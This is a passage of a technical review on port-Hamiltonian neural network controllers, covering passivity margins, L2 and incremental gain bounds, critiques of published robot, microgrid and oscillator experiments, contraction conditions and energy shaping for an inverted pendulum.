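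## Building the controller as a port-Hamiltonian system

A designer can build a passivity margin into a controller without solving a matrix inequality. The designer writes the controller's equations like those of a physical system, with stored energy, losses and a connection to the outside, and uses a neural network to define the stored energy. Training can then change the network freely, because the structure of the equations guarantees the margin.

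### A mass and a spring

A mass m slides along a rail. A spring of stiffness k ties it to a wall, friction with coefficient c slows it, and an outside force w pushes it. Let q be the spring's extension and p the momentum of the mass. The stored energy is

H = p²/(2m) + kq²/2

Its derivative with respect to q is the spring force kq, and its derivative with respect to p is the velocity p/m. The equations of motion need only these two derivatives:

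q̇ = ∂H/∂p, ṗ = −∂H/∂q − c ∂H/∂p + w

With the state x = (q, p), the same equations take the port-Hamiltonian form

ẋ = (J − R)∇H(x) + Gw, z = Gᵀ∇H(x)

where J = [0, 1; −1, 0], R = [0, 0; 0, c] and G = [0; 1]. The energy function H is the Hamiltonian. J describes the exchange of energy between spring and mass, and R describes friction. The input w and the output z form the port. Here z is the velocity of the mass, so wz is the power that the force delivers. Multiplying out gives the energy balance:

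dH/dt = ∇Hᵀ(J − R)∇H + ∇HᵀGw = −c(p/m)² + wz

J drops out because it is skew-symmetric (Jᵀ = −J), so the mass receives exactly the energy the spring gives up. Any system of this form is passive if J is skew-symmetric, R has no negative eigenvalues and H has a lower bound, the conditions listed in *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* (2025). A cart on an endless downhill track isn't passive because it meets the first two conditions but not the third, and can therefore deliver energy forever.

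When two port-Hamiltonian systems are connected through their ports, they form another port-Hamiltonian system, whose energy is the sum of their energies. van der Schaft (2024), in *Port-Hamiltonian nonlinear systems*, uses this property to design controllers. He argues that a controller that exploits the plant's physical structure, instead of compensating for it, tends to be simple and to tolerate changes in the plant's parameters.

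### A network as the energy function

Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate give the controller the same form. It reads y, keeps a state ξ and produces an output z, and the plant receives the command u = −z:

ξ̇ = [J − (αI + Λ)]∇H(ξ) + Gy

z = Gᵀ∇H(ξ)

H is now a network that takes ξ and returns a single number, the controller's energy. Training adjusts this network and also J, G and Λ. To keep J skew-symmetric, the program can train an unrestricted matrix Γ and set J = Γ − Γᵀ. To keep the entries of the diagonal matrix Λ positive, it trains their logarithms. Training does not choose the damping α. The designer fixes a margin ε > 0, and the program computes

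α = ελ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of GGᵀ

To see why this gives the margin, differentiate the energy along a trajectory:

dH/dt = ∇HᵀJ∇H − α|∇H|² − ∇HᵀΛ∇H + ∇HᵀGy

The first term is zero because J is skew-symmetric. The third can only lower the energy, because Λ is positive. The last equals z·y, because z = Gᵀ∇H. This leaves

dH/dt ≤ z·y − α|∇H|²

The output satisfies |z|² = ∇HᵀGGᵀ∇H ≤ λ|∇H|². The damping term α|∇H|² = ελ|∇H|² is therefore at least ε|z|², and

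dH/dt ≤ z·y − ε|z|²

This inequality means that the controller is output strictly passive with margin ε and storage function H. It limits the controller's L2 gain to 1/ε. If the plant is passive, the passivity theorem gives the same limit for the gain from measurement perturbation to command.

The proof requires only that H is differentiable and never negative. It holds for all values of the trainable parameters, so the parametrisation is unconstrained. Every controller that gradient descent produces therefore has the guarantee, even if training stops early.

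### Checking the bound by hand

Take one state variable with H = ξ²/2, G = 2, ε = 0.5 and Λ = 0. Then λ = 4 and α = 2, and the controller is

ξ̇ = −2ξ + 2y, z = 2ξ

Its transfer function is 4/(s + 2). The magnitude of a transfer function at s = iω is the factor by which the system amplifies a sine wave of frequency ω. Here the magnitude is 4/√(ω² + 4), which is largest for a constant signal (ω = 0), where it is 2. This equals 1/ε, so no smaller bound would hold.

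A steeper energy function doesn't raise this gain. With H = kξ²/2, the transfer function becomes 4k/(s + 2k), whose maximum gain is still 2. A larger k makes the output more sensitive to ξ, but it also makes ξ decay faster in the same proportion. Training can therefore make the controller respond faster without making it more sensitive to slowly changing errors.

Now let the controller act on a unit mass and read its velocity, with a measurement perturbation v. The mass obeys ẏ = −z, and the transfer function from v to z is

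4s / (s² + 2s + 4)

At ω = 2, the numerator is 8i and the denominator is 4i, so the gain is 2. This is the peak, and it again equals 1/ε. The table shows how the same loop changes with the margin.

| Margin ε | Damping α | Peak gain from v to command | Slowest decay rate (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

For slow signals, the controller acts like friction with coefficient 1/ε. Up to ε = 1, a larger margin makes the loop faster and less sensitive. At ε = 2, the friction is so weak that the mass takes longer to stop.

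The transfer function is zero at s = 0, so a constant sensor bias v produces no lasting command. As with the earlier cart, the mass settles at a velocity of −v and its position drifts, which the guarantee permits. The drift stops with a second control law that pulls the mass towards a target like a spring. With a stiffness of 1, a velocity bias of 0.01 metres per second shifts the resting position by 0.02 metres. But that law needs a position reading, and errors in that reading enter the loop outside the controller, so the controller's 1/ε bound does not apply to them.

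### Choosing the energy function

Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate require H to be non-negative and differentiable, and to grow without limit as |ξ| grows. They suggest three kinds of network for H: an ordinary feedforward network with smoothed ReLU units; an input-convex network, whose weights between layers must be positive to make H convex; and a network of smooth positive units. In the second and third, H also includes a small multiple of |ξ|².

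For some weights, unbounded activation functions do not ensure that the ordinary network's energy grows without limit, contrary to what the paper states. For example, the energy of the single unit H = log(1 + e^ξ) tends to zero as ξ goes to −∞. The gain bound still holds in such cases because its proof needs only H ≥ 0, but a bound on the energy no longer bounds the state.

In their experiments they use log cosh(Kξ + b), summed over its entries, with trainable K and b. Its gradient is Kᵀ tanh(Kξ + b), which is cheap to compute but never exceeds a fixed size. The damping then has a fixed limit too, so a large constant reading can overwhelm it. For example, let H = log cosh ξ with G = 2 and α = 2:

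ξ̇ = −2 tanh ξ + 2y, z = 2 tanh ξ

If a sensor sticks at 1.5 for ten seconds, ξ climbs to 10.7, although z never exceeds 2. After the reading returns to zero, ξ falls by only about 2 per second, and the output stays above 1.5 for nearly five more seconds. In controllers that accumulate an error, this behaviour is called windup. The L2 bound allows it because the long false reading has high energy. Adding 0.1ξ² to H limits the climb. The gradient of this term grows with ξ, so ξ settles at about 2.6 under the same stuck reading. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate include the term in their microgrid experiment but not in the other two.

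### Training through simulation

Backpropagation through time treats the closed loop as a neural ordinary differential equation, a network whose layers are the time steps of a simulated differential equation. Each round of training computes α from the current G, simulates the loop and updates the trainable parameters. The loss can be any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, so it can include terms for collisions or power sharing.

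Training through simulation can be slow. In the six-robot experiment, each run had 80 time steps, and 1,000 rounds took about 10 minutes on a workstation. The microgrid has much faster electrical dynamics, so simulating half a second took 20,000 steps, and 2,500 rounds took about an hour and a half.

For some tasks, the weights change during the horizon, which gives the controller more freedom but can also add energy. If H = kξ²/2 and k jumps from 1 to 4 while ξ = 1, the stored energy jumps from 0.5 to 2 without any input. The proof above lacks a term for energy added this way. The designer must therefore freeze the weights at the end of the horizon, and the guarantee applies from then on.

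### Controllers that communicate only with neighbours

Distributed control requires certain entries of the weight matrices to be zero. Port-Hamiltonian controllers preserve these zeros, but recurrent equilibrium networks generally do not. If each unit of the plant has its own controller, J is block-diagonal, H is a sum of local energies, and G has nonzero blocks only where two units can communicate. The damping αI is diagonal, so it adds no connections between units.

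Unit i uses G to read its neighbours' measurements. Its output uses Gᵀ, so the neighbours must also send it the gradients of their energies. The eigenvalue λ depends on the whole of G, so the designer has to recompute α when a unit joins or leaves. But λ need not grow with the size of the plant. In a ring where each controller gives its own reading a weight of 1 and each neighbour's reading a weight of 0.5, λ is 4 for both six units and six hundred.

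### An earlier design without a gain bound

Furieri, Galimberti and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Neural Network Control with Dependability Guarantees*, had already proposed port-Hamiltonian neural network controllers. They assume the plant is port-Hamiltonian too. Plant and controller then form one larger port-Hamiltonian system whose total energy cannot increase, and LaSalle's theorem gives the set of states the loop approaches. This holds for any weights that stay constant after the horizon.

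Their controller's damping matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, so it can be zero. On the unit mass with H = ξ²/2 and G = 2, zero damping turns the controller 4/(s + 2) into 4/s, which acts as a spring. The transfer function from v to z becomes 4s/(s² + 4), which is infinite at ω = 2. A tiny measurement error at that frequency makes the mass swing further in every cycle. If the mass has friction with coefficient 0.2, the peak gain is finite but still about 20, and it depends on the plant's friction, which the designer may not know. With α = 2, the gain bound of 2 holds for every passive plant.

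Damping in the controller also affects where the plant comes to rest. Suppose a spring of stiffness 1 pulls the mass towards zero, friction slows it, and the undamped controller starts at ξ = 1 while the mass starts at zero. The mass comes to rest at −0.4, where the two springs balance. If the controller has positive damping, ξ̇ = 0 and a zero reading together imply ∇H = 0, so the command is zero and the mass comes to rest at zero.

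Zero damping does have one advantage in training. Furieri and colleagues prove that the product of derivatives in backpropagation cannot vanish in a loop without any losses. Let Z be the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one, and let Ψ be the exchange matrix of the whole loop. In a lossless system, ZᵀΨZ stays equal to Ψ, so

‖Ψ‖ = ‖ZᵀΨZ‖ ≤ ‖Z‖²‖Ψ‖, and therefore ‖Z‖ ≥ 1

The gain bound needs positive α, so a designer who wants that bound gives up this result. This may matter little in practice, since the norms stayed above about 10 over 100 layers in the paper's experiment, which had damping in both plant and controller. The theorem does not rule out an exploding product.

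### Twelve robots in formation

Furieri and colleagues tested their design on 12 simulated robots that had to cross the plane to assigned positions. Each robot was a point mass with friction, and an existing guidance law pulled it towards its target like a spring. Each robot exchanged information with two others. Without further control, the robots collided near the centre and had not reached their targets after 5 seconds. After 300 rounds of training from a single starting arrangement, they arrived in time without colliding. When the researchers shifted the starting states by up to 0.5, 95% of runs remained free of collisions.

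They compared this controller with an ordinary three-layer tanh network with the same communication limits. Since the ordinary network had constant weights, they also trained a port-Hamiltonian controller with a similar number of constant weights. The table gives the accumulated penalty for distance and control effort in the collision-avoidance task.

| Controller | Trainable numbers | Cost over 5 s | Cost over 50 s |
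|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1,944 | 37,308 | 1,205,319 |
| Port-Hamiltonian, constant weights | 1,680 | 38,355 | 39,232 |
| Port-Hamiltonian, changing weights | 24,480 | 34,358 | 34,618 |

Over the training horizon, the ordinary network did slightly better than the port-Hamiltonian controller of similar size. Over a horizon ten times as long, its loss was 32 times as high because the robots went into large oscillations. Springs and friction make this plant stable on its own, so the network destabilised it. In an easier task without collision avoidance, the network's loss rose from 31,433 to 51,133, while that of the constant-weight port-Hamiltonian controller rose from 31,446 to 31,494. Each task used only one ordinary network, so these results don't show how often the failure happens.

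The researchers also stopped training early and ran the unfinished controllers.

| Training completed | Collisions | Cost over 5 s | Cost over 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 248 | 48,809 | 64,666 |
| 25% | 28 | 38,149 | 40,078 |
| 50% | 2 | 35,769 | 36,088 |
| 75% | 0 | 34,980 | 35,254 |
| 100% | 0 | 34,358 | 34,618 |

Even after only 5% of its training, the controller kept the loop stable, as the theory predicts. But it produced 248 collisions, because only the training objective penalizes them. An engineer who trains on real robots would need a separate safeguard against collisions.

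### Six wheeled robots

Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate simulated the design with a gain bound on six 6-kilogram wheeled robots, again communicating in a ring. The robots had to reach a common forward speed without colliding. The margin ε = 0.125 limited the gain to 8. Such a robot cannot move sideways, so no continuous, memoryless control law can stabilise it at a chosen position and heading. This was one reason to let the weights change during the 5-second horizon.

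Training used 20 starting states within 0.05 of a nominal one, and testing used new states from the same region. The robots' speeds converged, and every two robots stayed more than 0.5 metres apart, the distance below which they would touch.

This plant is passive from the motor inputs to the measured velocities, so the theory applies once the weights are frozen. Its energy is purely kinetic, and the model includes friction. The total energy of the robots and controllers therefore keeps falling while any robot moves, and all the robots eventually stop. Their speeds are then equal, but they would be with an untrained controller too. Training improves the robots' behavior in the first few seconds and the distances between them, and the guarantee covers neither.

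### A microgrid of six units

The other experiment used a direct-current microgrid with six generating units and seven power lines. The controllers had to hold the weighted average voltage at 50 volts and divide a total load of about 672 watts in fixed proportions. Training used one starting state. In tests from ten random starting states, the average voltage converged to 50 volts, and each unit's voltage stayed within 5% of that value.

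Here ε = 2, so the controller's gain from measured currents to commanded voltages is at most 0.5. The reported figures don't fit this bound directly. With the load shared as intended, the root sum of squares of the six currents is about 6.1 amperes, so over long times the root sum of squares of the controllers' voltages could be at most about 3 volts. Holding six units near 50 volts requires about 124 volts. More simply, a passive controller in the negative-feedback loop that the passivity theorem assumes cannot supply power indefinitely, but the loads draw power all the time.

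Something outside the paper's formula for the controller must therefore supply a constant offset of about 50 volts. The difficulty disappears if the readings and commands are deviations from the intended operating point, because the grid is linear and its deviations are passive from voltage to current. An engineer who copies the design would still have to add the offset, and errors in it would shift the operating point.

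### Sixty-four oscillators and the wrong port

In their paper on coupled oscillators, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate applied the controller to the Kuramoto model, a standard model of synchronisation. Each of N oscillators has a phase ϑᵢ and a natural frequency ωᵢ, and the command uᵢ scales its coupling to its neighbours:

ϑ̇ᵢ = ωᵢ + (K uᵢ/N) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ sin(ϑⱼ − ϑᵢ)

K is the coupling strength, and Pᵢⱼ is 1 if oscillators i and j are connected and 0 otherwise. With 64 oscillators, ε = 0.85 and a horizon of 3 seconds, the trained controllers brought all phases together on a complete graph, a random graph, a square lattice and a small-world graph. The oscillators stayed together after the horizon, which the paper presents as a demonstration of closed-loop stability.

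The stability argument measures the frequencies, yᵢ = ϑ̇ᵢ, and differentiates the model to get

ẏᵢ = νᵢ, νᵢ = (K uᵢ/N) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ cos(ϑⱼ − ϑᵢ)(yⱼ − yᵢ)

With the storage function V = ½|y|², dV/dt = ν·y, so the plant is passive from ν to y. However, the passivity theorem requires the plant to be passive from u, the signal that the controller sends.

The plant is not passive from u to y. Suppose all oscillators run at the same nonzero frequency c. Every difference yⱼ − yᵢ is then zero, so ν is zero whatever the controller does, and the frequencies and phase differences never change. If each command is uᵢ = −c, the supply rate u·y is constant at −64c². Passivity would then require a storage function that decreases at least that fast forever, which is impossible because a storage function cannot be negative.

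The small-gain theorem cannot replace the passivity theorem here because the plant has no finite gain. When u is zero, the frequencies stay constant, so the output has unlimited energy without any input. The differentiated equation also leaves out a term that arises when uᵢ changes with time. The controller has its margin of 0.85, but the theorems guarantee nothing about this closed loop, so the simulations are the only evidence that it synchronises.

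If the controller in the simplified model read yᵢ(K/N) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ cos(ϑⱼ − ϑᵢ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) instead of yᵢ, the product of its command and reading would equal dV/dt, and the two would form a valid port.

### Bounds and tests for bad readings

None of the four experiments perturbs the measurements, in the main texts or the appendices, although small input changes are the reason for bounding the gain. The two robot experiments and the microgrid experiment vary the starting states, and the oscillator experiment varies the network that connects the oscillators. A changed starting state affects only the constant in the L2 bound, and a changed network adds no measurement error, so these runs cannot test the factor 1/ε. In one appendix, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate feed a sine wave into a controller, but without a plant, to compare ways of simulating the controller.

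A useful test would add sine waves of different frequencies to each reading and compare the energy of the resulting change in the command with that of the perturbation. The frequency matters because, in the unit-mass loop, a constant error stops affecting the command after a few seconds, while an error at 2 radians per second produces a change in the command twice its size. For a nonlinear controller, the test would also have to vary the amplitude.

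Such a test should record peaks separately from energy. In the unit-mass loop, the energy gain is 2, but an error that never exceeds 0.1 and changes sign at the worst moments can drive the command to 0.26. A motor that saturates at 0.2 would reach its limit even though the energy bound holds.

*Port-Hamiltonian Control and Structure-Preserving Algorithm for Grid-Forming SVGs* (2026) studies a device that supports the voltage of a power grid. Its controller is an explicit formula with no neural network. The paper proves that the stored energy decays exponentially towards a level proportional to the squared peaks of the disturbance and of an error added to the command, which is a form of input-to-state stability. The error can represent the effect of a computer updating the command only at intervals.

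The same bound covers a measurement error only after it is converted into a command error. The controller there is h = Ax/|x|² for a state with two variables, and its slope is A/|x|². Near x = 0, even a tiny measurement error would change the command enormously, so the conversion works only while the state stays away from x = 0.

### Plants that fit the guarantee

The same mistake is easy to make with a simpler, more common plant than the oscillators, such as a unit mass. The mass is passive from force to velocity. If the controller 4/(s + 2) receives the mass's position instead, the closed loop's characteristic equation becomes s³ + 2s² + 4 = 0, and the mass oscillates with an amplitude that doubles every 2.3 seconds, even though the controller still has its margin of 0.5. The loop has equal numbers of commands and measurements, as the design requires, but each measurement must also be the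 one whose product with the command is the power entering the plant.

If the plant isn't passive but has a finite gain, the small-gain theorem can guarantee closed-loop stability instead. The controller's gain is at most 1/ε, so the theorem requires the plant's gain to be below ε. This excludes a free mass, whose gain from force to velocity is infinite.

Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, propose another controller with a guaranteed gain bound. They object that port-Hamiltonian controllers are slow to train because training requires numerically integrating a differential equation. Their controller works in discrete time. It alternates linear systems of limited gain with static networks of limited slope, and adds each layer's input to its output. If a linear system has gain 0.5 and the network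 after it has slope 1, the layer's gain is at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and three such layers have a gain of at most 1.5³, or about 3.4. Their parametrisation keeps the controller's total gain below a chosen value for all weights.

This design allows the number of measurements to differ from the number of commands. Its linear parts can process all time steps in parallel when the whole input sequence is known in advance, but this helps less in an ordinary feedback simulation, where each reading depends on earlier commands. The guarantee requires a known, finite plant gain or a first controller that already stabilises the plant. For a passive plant with unknown parameters and no finite gain, the port-Hamiltonian controller is still the better fit.

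An engineer without a plant model might learn one from data. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* gives a method for fitting a port-Hamiltonian network to noisy measurements and proves that the estimates are consistent under its assumptions about the noise. But the structure of such a model makes it passive whatever the data, so its passivity is not evidence that the real plant is passive. That evidence has to come from physics or from measurements of the energy the plant takes in and gives back.

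## Whether nearby inputs then give nearby outputs

The port-Hamiltonian construction bounds a controller's L2 gain but not its incremental gain. The L2 bound holds for any non-negative energy function, including one with several minima. When the energy function has several minima, two almost identical readings can produce very different commands.

### A controller balanced between two wells

Give a controller with one state variable the energy

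H = (ξ² − 1)²/4

This function has wells at ξ = −1 and ξ = 1, with a ridge between them at ξ = 0. With G = 1 and ε = 0.5, the damping α is 0.5 and the controller is

ξ̇ = 0.5(ξ − ξ³) + y, z = ξ³ − ξ

If the state starts at ξ = 0 and the reading is exactly zero, the state stays on the ridge and the output is zero forever. If the reading is instead 0.001 too high for one second, the state moves to 0.0013, drifts away from the ridge and falls into the well at 1. The output peaks at a magnitude of 0.385 about 14 seconds after the error began. A smaller error delays the response without making it smaller. An error of one millionth, also lasting one second, produces the same peak after 27 seconds.

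Once the error has ended, dH/dt = −0.5z². H falls from 0.25 to zero, so the output energy is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The gain bound for this controller is

‖z‖² ≤ 4‖y‖² + 1

where the 1 comes from the energy stored at the start, so the bound holds comfortably. An incremental gain allows no such constant when two copies of the controller start in the same state. In the first case the readings differ by 0.001 in root energy and the outputs by 0.71, a ratio of about 700. In the second the ratio is about 700,000. No finite incremental gain covers every error.

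Nearby inputs can still give very different outputs when the state starts in a well. From ξ = 1, a constant reading of −0.19 leaves the state on the right-hand side, and the output settles at −0.38. A constant reading of −0.20 pushes the state over the ridge after about 35 seconds, and the output rises to 0.385 on the way.

### The incremental theorem and its networks

Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate exclude such energies in a second theorem, which assumes that H is twice differentiable and that the eigenvalues of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, all lie between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. H is then strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, and it has a single minimum. The double well doesn't meet this condition because its second derivative at the ridge is −1. They claim that under these assumptions, with the same damping as before (α = ελ), the incremental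 gain is at most 1/ε.

Three proposed kinds of energy function meet the condition. The simplest is a quadratic function with a trainable matrix, but its linear gradient makes the whole controller linear.

A monotone network defines the gradient of H instead of H itself:

∇H(ξ) = Wᵀσ(Wξ + b) + cξ

The Hessian is WᵀDW + cI, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes of the activation function σ. These slopes lie between 0 and S, so c₁ = c and c₂ = c + Sλ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW.

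An input-convex network plus c|ξ|² also works, with c₁ = 2c. The paper suggests computing its constants by automatic differentiation. However, this gives the Hessian only at chosen states, so the largest eigenvalue found may be smaller than the true c₂.

The log cosh energy of the wheeled-robot controllers is convex, but its curvature tends to zero far from the minimum, so the incremental theorem doesn't apply. In the microgrid controller, the extra term 0.1|ξ|² gives c₁ = 0.2.

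### A missing term in the proof

The proof follows a very small difference δξ between two copies of the controller and assigns it the storage function

V = ½ δξᵀ∇²H(ξ) δξ

V changes for two reasons. The difference δξ changes, and so does the Hessian, because ξ moves. The full derivative is

dV/dt = δξᵀ∇²H(ξ) δξ̇ + ½ δξᵀ (d/dt ∇²H(ξ)) δξ

The proof in the 2024 preprint contains only the first term. The second term is zero if H is quadratic, so the theorem is correct for linear controllers. For other choices of H, the second term can be positive and has no fixed upper bound, because the reading determines how fast ξ changes.

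Comparing two copies a finite distance apart leads to the same difficulty. Camlibel and van der Schaft (2022), in *Port-Hamiltonian systems and monotonicity*, derive an inequality that, for these controllers, takes the form

(∇H(ξ₁) − ∇H(ξ₂)) · (ξ̇₁ − ξ̇₂) ≤ (z₁ − z₂) · (y₁ − y₂)

This relation holds for every differentiable H, including the double well. If H is quadratic, the left side is the time derivative of an energy that depends only on the difference ξ₁ − ξ₂, and integrating it gives an incremental bound. For other H, the left side is generally not the derivative of any such energy.

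### How far the gain exceeds the claim

A missing term does not by itself make a theorem false, but a controller with one state variable provides a counterexample. Let G = 1, ε = 0.5 and

H′(ξ) = ξ + √14 log(1 + exp(√14 ξ))

This is a monotone network with a single unit. Its slope rises from c₁ = 1 on the left to c₂ = 15 on the right. According to the theorem, its incremental gain is at most 2.

Two copies start at ξ = −3, where the slope is almost exactly 1, and the same reading holds both there. One copy also receives an error that grows in proportion to exp(0.5t) and stops when it reaches 0.001. The states then differ by 0.001, and the error and the output difference have each accumulated an energy of 10⁻⁶. Next, a strong, very short pulse in the shared reading moves both copies to ξ = 3, so quickly that the difference between their states barely changes. The slope there is 15, so the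 outputs now differ by 0.015. This difference decays at 7.5 per second, which adds 15 × 10⁻⁶ to the energy of the output difference. The total is 16 times the energy of the error, so the incremental gain is at least 4, twice the claimed limit.

For general constants, the same experiment gives a gain of at least

(1/ε) √((1 + c₂/c₁)/4)

which exceeds 1/ε whenever c₂ is more than three times c₁. The common pulse could be an ordinary event, such as a collision that changes the plant's velocity abruptly. A small sensor error from just before the event then has a much larger effect on the command.

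With one state variable, a correct bound does exist. Write Δ for the difference between the copies and h for the average slope of H′ between their states, so that Δξ̇ = −εhΔξ + Δy and Δz = hΔξ. Define

γ = (c₁ + c₂) / (2ε√(c₁c₂)), P = (c₁ + c₂) / (2ε)

Multiplying out confirms that

γ²Δy² − Δz² − d(PΔξ²)/dt = (γΔy − √(c₁c₂) Δξ)² + (h − c₁)(c₂ − h)Δξ²

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the incremental gain is at most γ. In the example γ is 4.13, and the gain reached 4 in the experiment. γ equals 1/ε only if c₁ = c₂. As c₁ approaches zero, γ grows without limit, so flat stretches in H, such as those of log cosh, are a problem.

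The gap affects only the incremental theorem, and the ordinary gain bound of 1/ε stands. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate posted a second version of the preprint ten days after the first, but its file is the same size, so it is unlikely to contain a longer proof. They published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2026. Before relying on the theorem, an engineer should check whether the journal version restricts H or changes the bound.

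### Two steady responses to the same input

With two or more state variables, there may be no finite incremental gain at all, even if H is strictly convex. The Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, shows why. Let the controller's state be (q, p), with

H = p²/2 + q²/2 + q⁴/4

J = [0, 1; −1, 0], G = [0; 1] and ε = 0.05. The damping α is then 0.05 and the controller is

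q̇ = p − 0.05(q + q³), ṗ = −(q + q³) − 0.05p + y, z = p

The curvature of H is at least 1. If H continues with constant curvature beyond |q| = 2, its curvature is also at most c₂ = 13. According to the theorem, the incremental gain is then at most 20.

Harmonic balance, which approximates each response by a sine wave, gives two stable oscillations for the reading y = 0.4 cos(1.5t). The output swings by about 0.5 either way in one and by about 2 in the other. Both are possible because a stiffening spring oscillates faster at larger amplitudes. At small amplitudes this spring's natural frequency is about 1, well below the driving frequency of 1.5, and the response is weak. At an amplitude near 1.3 the natural frequency rises to about 1.5, and resonance can sustain the motion.

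Suppose two copies start from rest with this reading, and one receives a single extra pulse that moves it from one oscillation to the other. After the pulse, both copies receive identical readings, but their outputs differ forever. The difference in the readings has finite energy and the difference in the outputs has infinite energy, so no incremental gain exists.

A controller with one state variable avoids this by itself, because two copies with the same reading always approach each other when H is strictly convex. The closed loop may not avoid it. Let such a controller, with H = ξ²/2 + ξ⁴/4, G = 1 and α = 0.05, brake a unit mass whose velocity reading has an error v. Eliminating the velocity gives

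ξ̈ + 0.05(1 + 3ξ²)ξ̇ + ξ + ξ³ = v̇

This is again a driven Duffing oscillator. If the sensor error has amplitude 0.27 and frequency 1.5, the command can settle into an oscillation that peaks at about 0.4 or one that peaks at about 4, depending on what happened earlier. The passivity theorem limits the root-mean-square command to 20 times the root-mean-square error, and both oscillations are within that limit.

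### What convexity does guarantee

A strictly convex energy still gives the full 1/ε bound when one of the two readings is constant. Let the controller rest at ξ̄ under a constant reading ȳ, with output z̄. Measure the height of H above its tangent at ξ̄:

S = H(ξ) − H(ξ̄) − ∇H(ξ̄) · (ξ − ξ̄)

Convexity ensures that S is never negative. Since ∇H(ξ̄) doesn't change with time, no term is missing from the derivative, and

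dS/dt ≤ (z − z̄) · (y − ȳ) − ε|z − z̄|²

If the true reading is constant and the controller has settled, a reading error v changes the output by at most ‖v‖/ε in root energy. Control theorists call this property shifted passivity. *Conditions on Shifted Passivity of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2017) notes that earlier work had established it for convex energies with constant matrices, and gives conditions for matrices that depend on the state.

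This suits the microgrid, which is meant to operate near a fixed voltage. Comparing with a resting state also cancels any constant offset in the command. Camlibel and van der Schaft point out that a physical system with an internal constant source is not port-Hamiltonian, but it can satisfy their inequality for differences. The guarantee does not cover an error that arrives while the true reading is changing.

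### Contraction

With a contracting controller, nearby inputs give nearby outputs even when the readings change over time, because the effect of an old error fades. The double well and the Duffing controller are not contracting, since each can preserve a difference indefinitely.

A port-Hamiltonian controller with a convex energy contracts if its damping is strong enough. Suppose Λ = 0, and let j be the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. The difference Δξ between two copies obeys

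Δξ̇ = (J − αI)H̄Δξ + GΔy

where H̄ is the average Hessian between the two states. Its eigenvalues also lie between c₁ and c₂. Split H̄ into its midpoint, (c₁ + c₂)/2 times the identity, and a remainder of norm at most (c₂ − c₁)/2. J drops out of the first part because it is skew-symmetric. What is left shows that, when Δy = 0, the distance |Δξ| shrinks at least at the rate

ρ = α(c₁ + c₂)/2 − √(α² + j²) (c₂ − c₁)/2

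This rate is positive exactly when

2α√(c₁c₂) > j(c₂ − c₁)

The incremental gain is then at most λc₂/ρ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of GGᵀ. If J = 0, this becomes c₂/(c₁ε), a looser version of the bound for one state variable. The same factor also limits the peak difference between outputs. If two copies start in the same state and their readings never differ by more than 0.01, their outputs never differ by more than 0.01λc₂/ρ.

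For the Duffing controller, the condition requires α to exceed 1.66, while the theorem's formula gives 0.05. With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3, j = 1, λ = 1 and α = 2, the condition holds and the incremental gain is at most 1.7, compared with the theorem's bound of 0.5.

The microgrid controller has Λ = 10I, which adds 10 to its damping. With c₁ = 0.2, it is guaranteed to contract if j is at most 1 and c₂ is at most 80, so whether this guarantee applies depends on the trained weights. A designer using a monotone network can compute c₁, c₂ and j in each round of training and raise α whenever the condition fails, while the parametrisation remains unconstrained.

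Recurrent equilibrium networks guarantee contraction and a chosen incremental gain by construction, for any values of the trainable parameters. Their storage function is a quadratic with a constant matrix, so its derivative has no extra term from a changing matrix. *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* extends the construction to continuous time, where it also works for any parameter values.

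As the braked mass shows, a contracting controller and a passive plant can form a loop that does not contract. The small-gain theorem, applied to incremental gains, rules this out if the plant's incremental gain is small enough. The thesis *Parametrising Neural Feedback Policies with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (2025) presents controllers that guarantee contraction and a Lipschitz bound for the closed loop itself with certain nonlinear plants, even if the sensors do not measure the full state.

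### The cost of a single minimum

A strictly convex energy has one minimum, so under any constant reading the controller can rest in only one state and cannot use its state to store a decision. The vehicle with two possible targets, discussed earlier, needed such memory to tolerate reading errors near the boundary between them. A double-well controller could store the choice of target. The ridge between its wells keeps the two choices apart but also makes the controller sensitive. A designer who needs this memory could keep the switching logic separate and require a finite incremental gain only from the controller that runs between decisions.

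The restriction also matters when a network models a physical plant. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nghiem (2026), in *Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, argue that convex networks cannot represent a plant with several isolated stable equilibria, such as a chain of pendulums. They multiply a positive network by a factor that is zero at each known equilibrium and rises to 1 a short distance away. This makes every known equilibrium a local minimum of the energy, whatever the weights. Their model was more accurate than an input-convex network in two simulated examples, but the designer must know the stable equilibria in advance.

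A tight incremental limit has drawbacks even where one minimum is enough. In the F-16 tests of recurrent equilibrium networks, tighter limits led to larger prediction errors. For a port-Hamiltonian controller, a similar trade-off depends on the ratio c₂/c₁. A ratio near 1 brings the incremental gain close to 1/ε but makes the controller almost linear. A large ratio allows strongly nonlinear responses, but the controller then needs more damping to contract.

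## Reshaping the energy of the whole closed loop

A controller that only drains energy from a pendulum leaves it hanging down. Holding it upright requires a closed loop whose energy is lowest in that position. *Introduction to Passivity-based Control* (2026) divides this task into energy shaping, which moves the energy minimum to the target, and damping injection, which makes the state settle there.

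### Turning a pendulum's energy upside down

Let a motor at the hinge apply a torque u, and let θ be the angle from upright:

m l² θ̈ = m g l sin θ + u

The potential energy, −m g l (1 − cos θ), is highest at θ = 0. Adding k(1 − cos θ) gives the desired energy

H_d = ½ m l² θ̇² + (k − m g l)(1 − cos θ)

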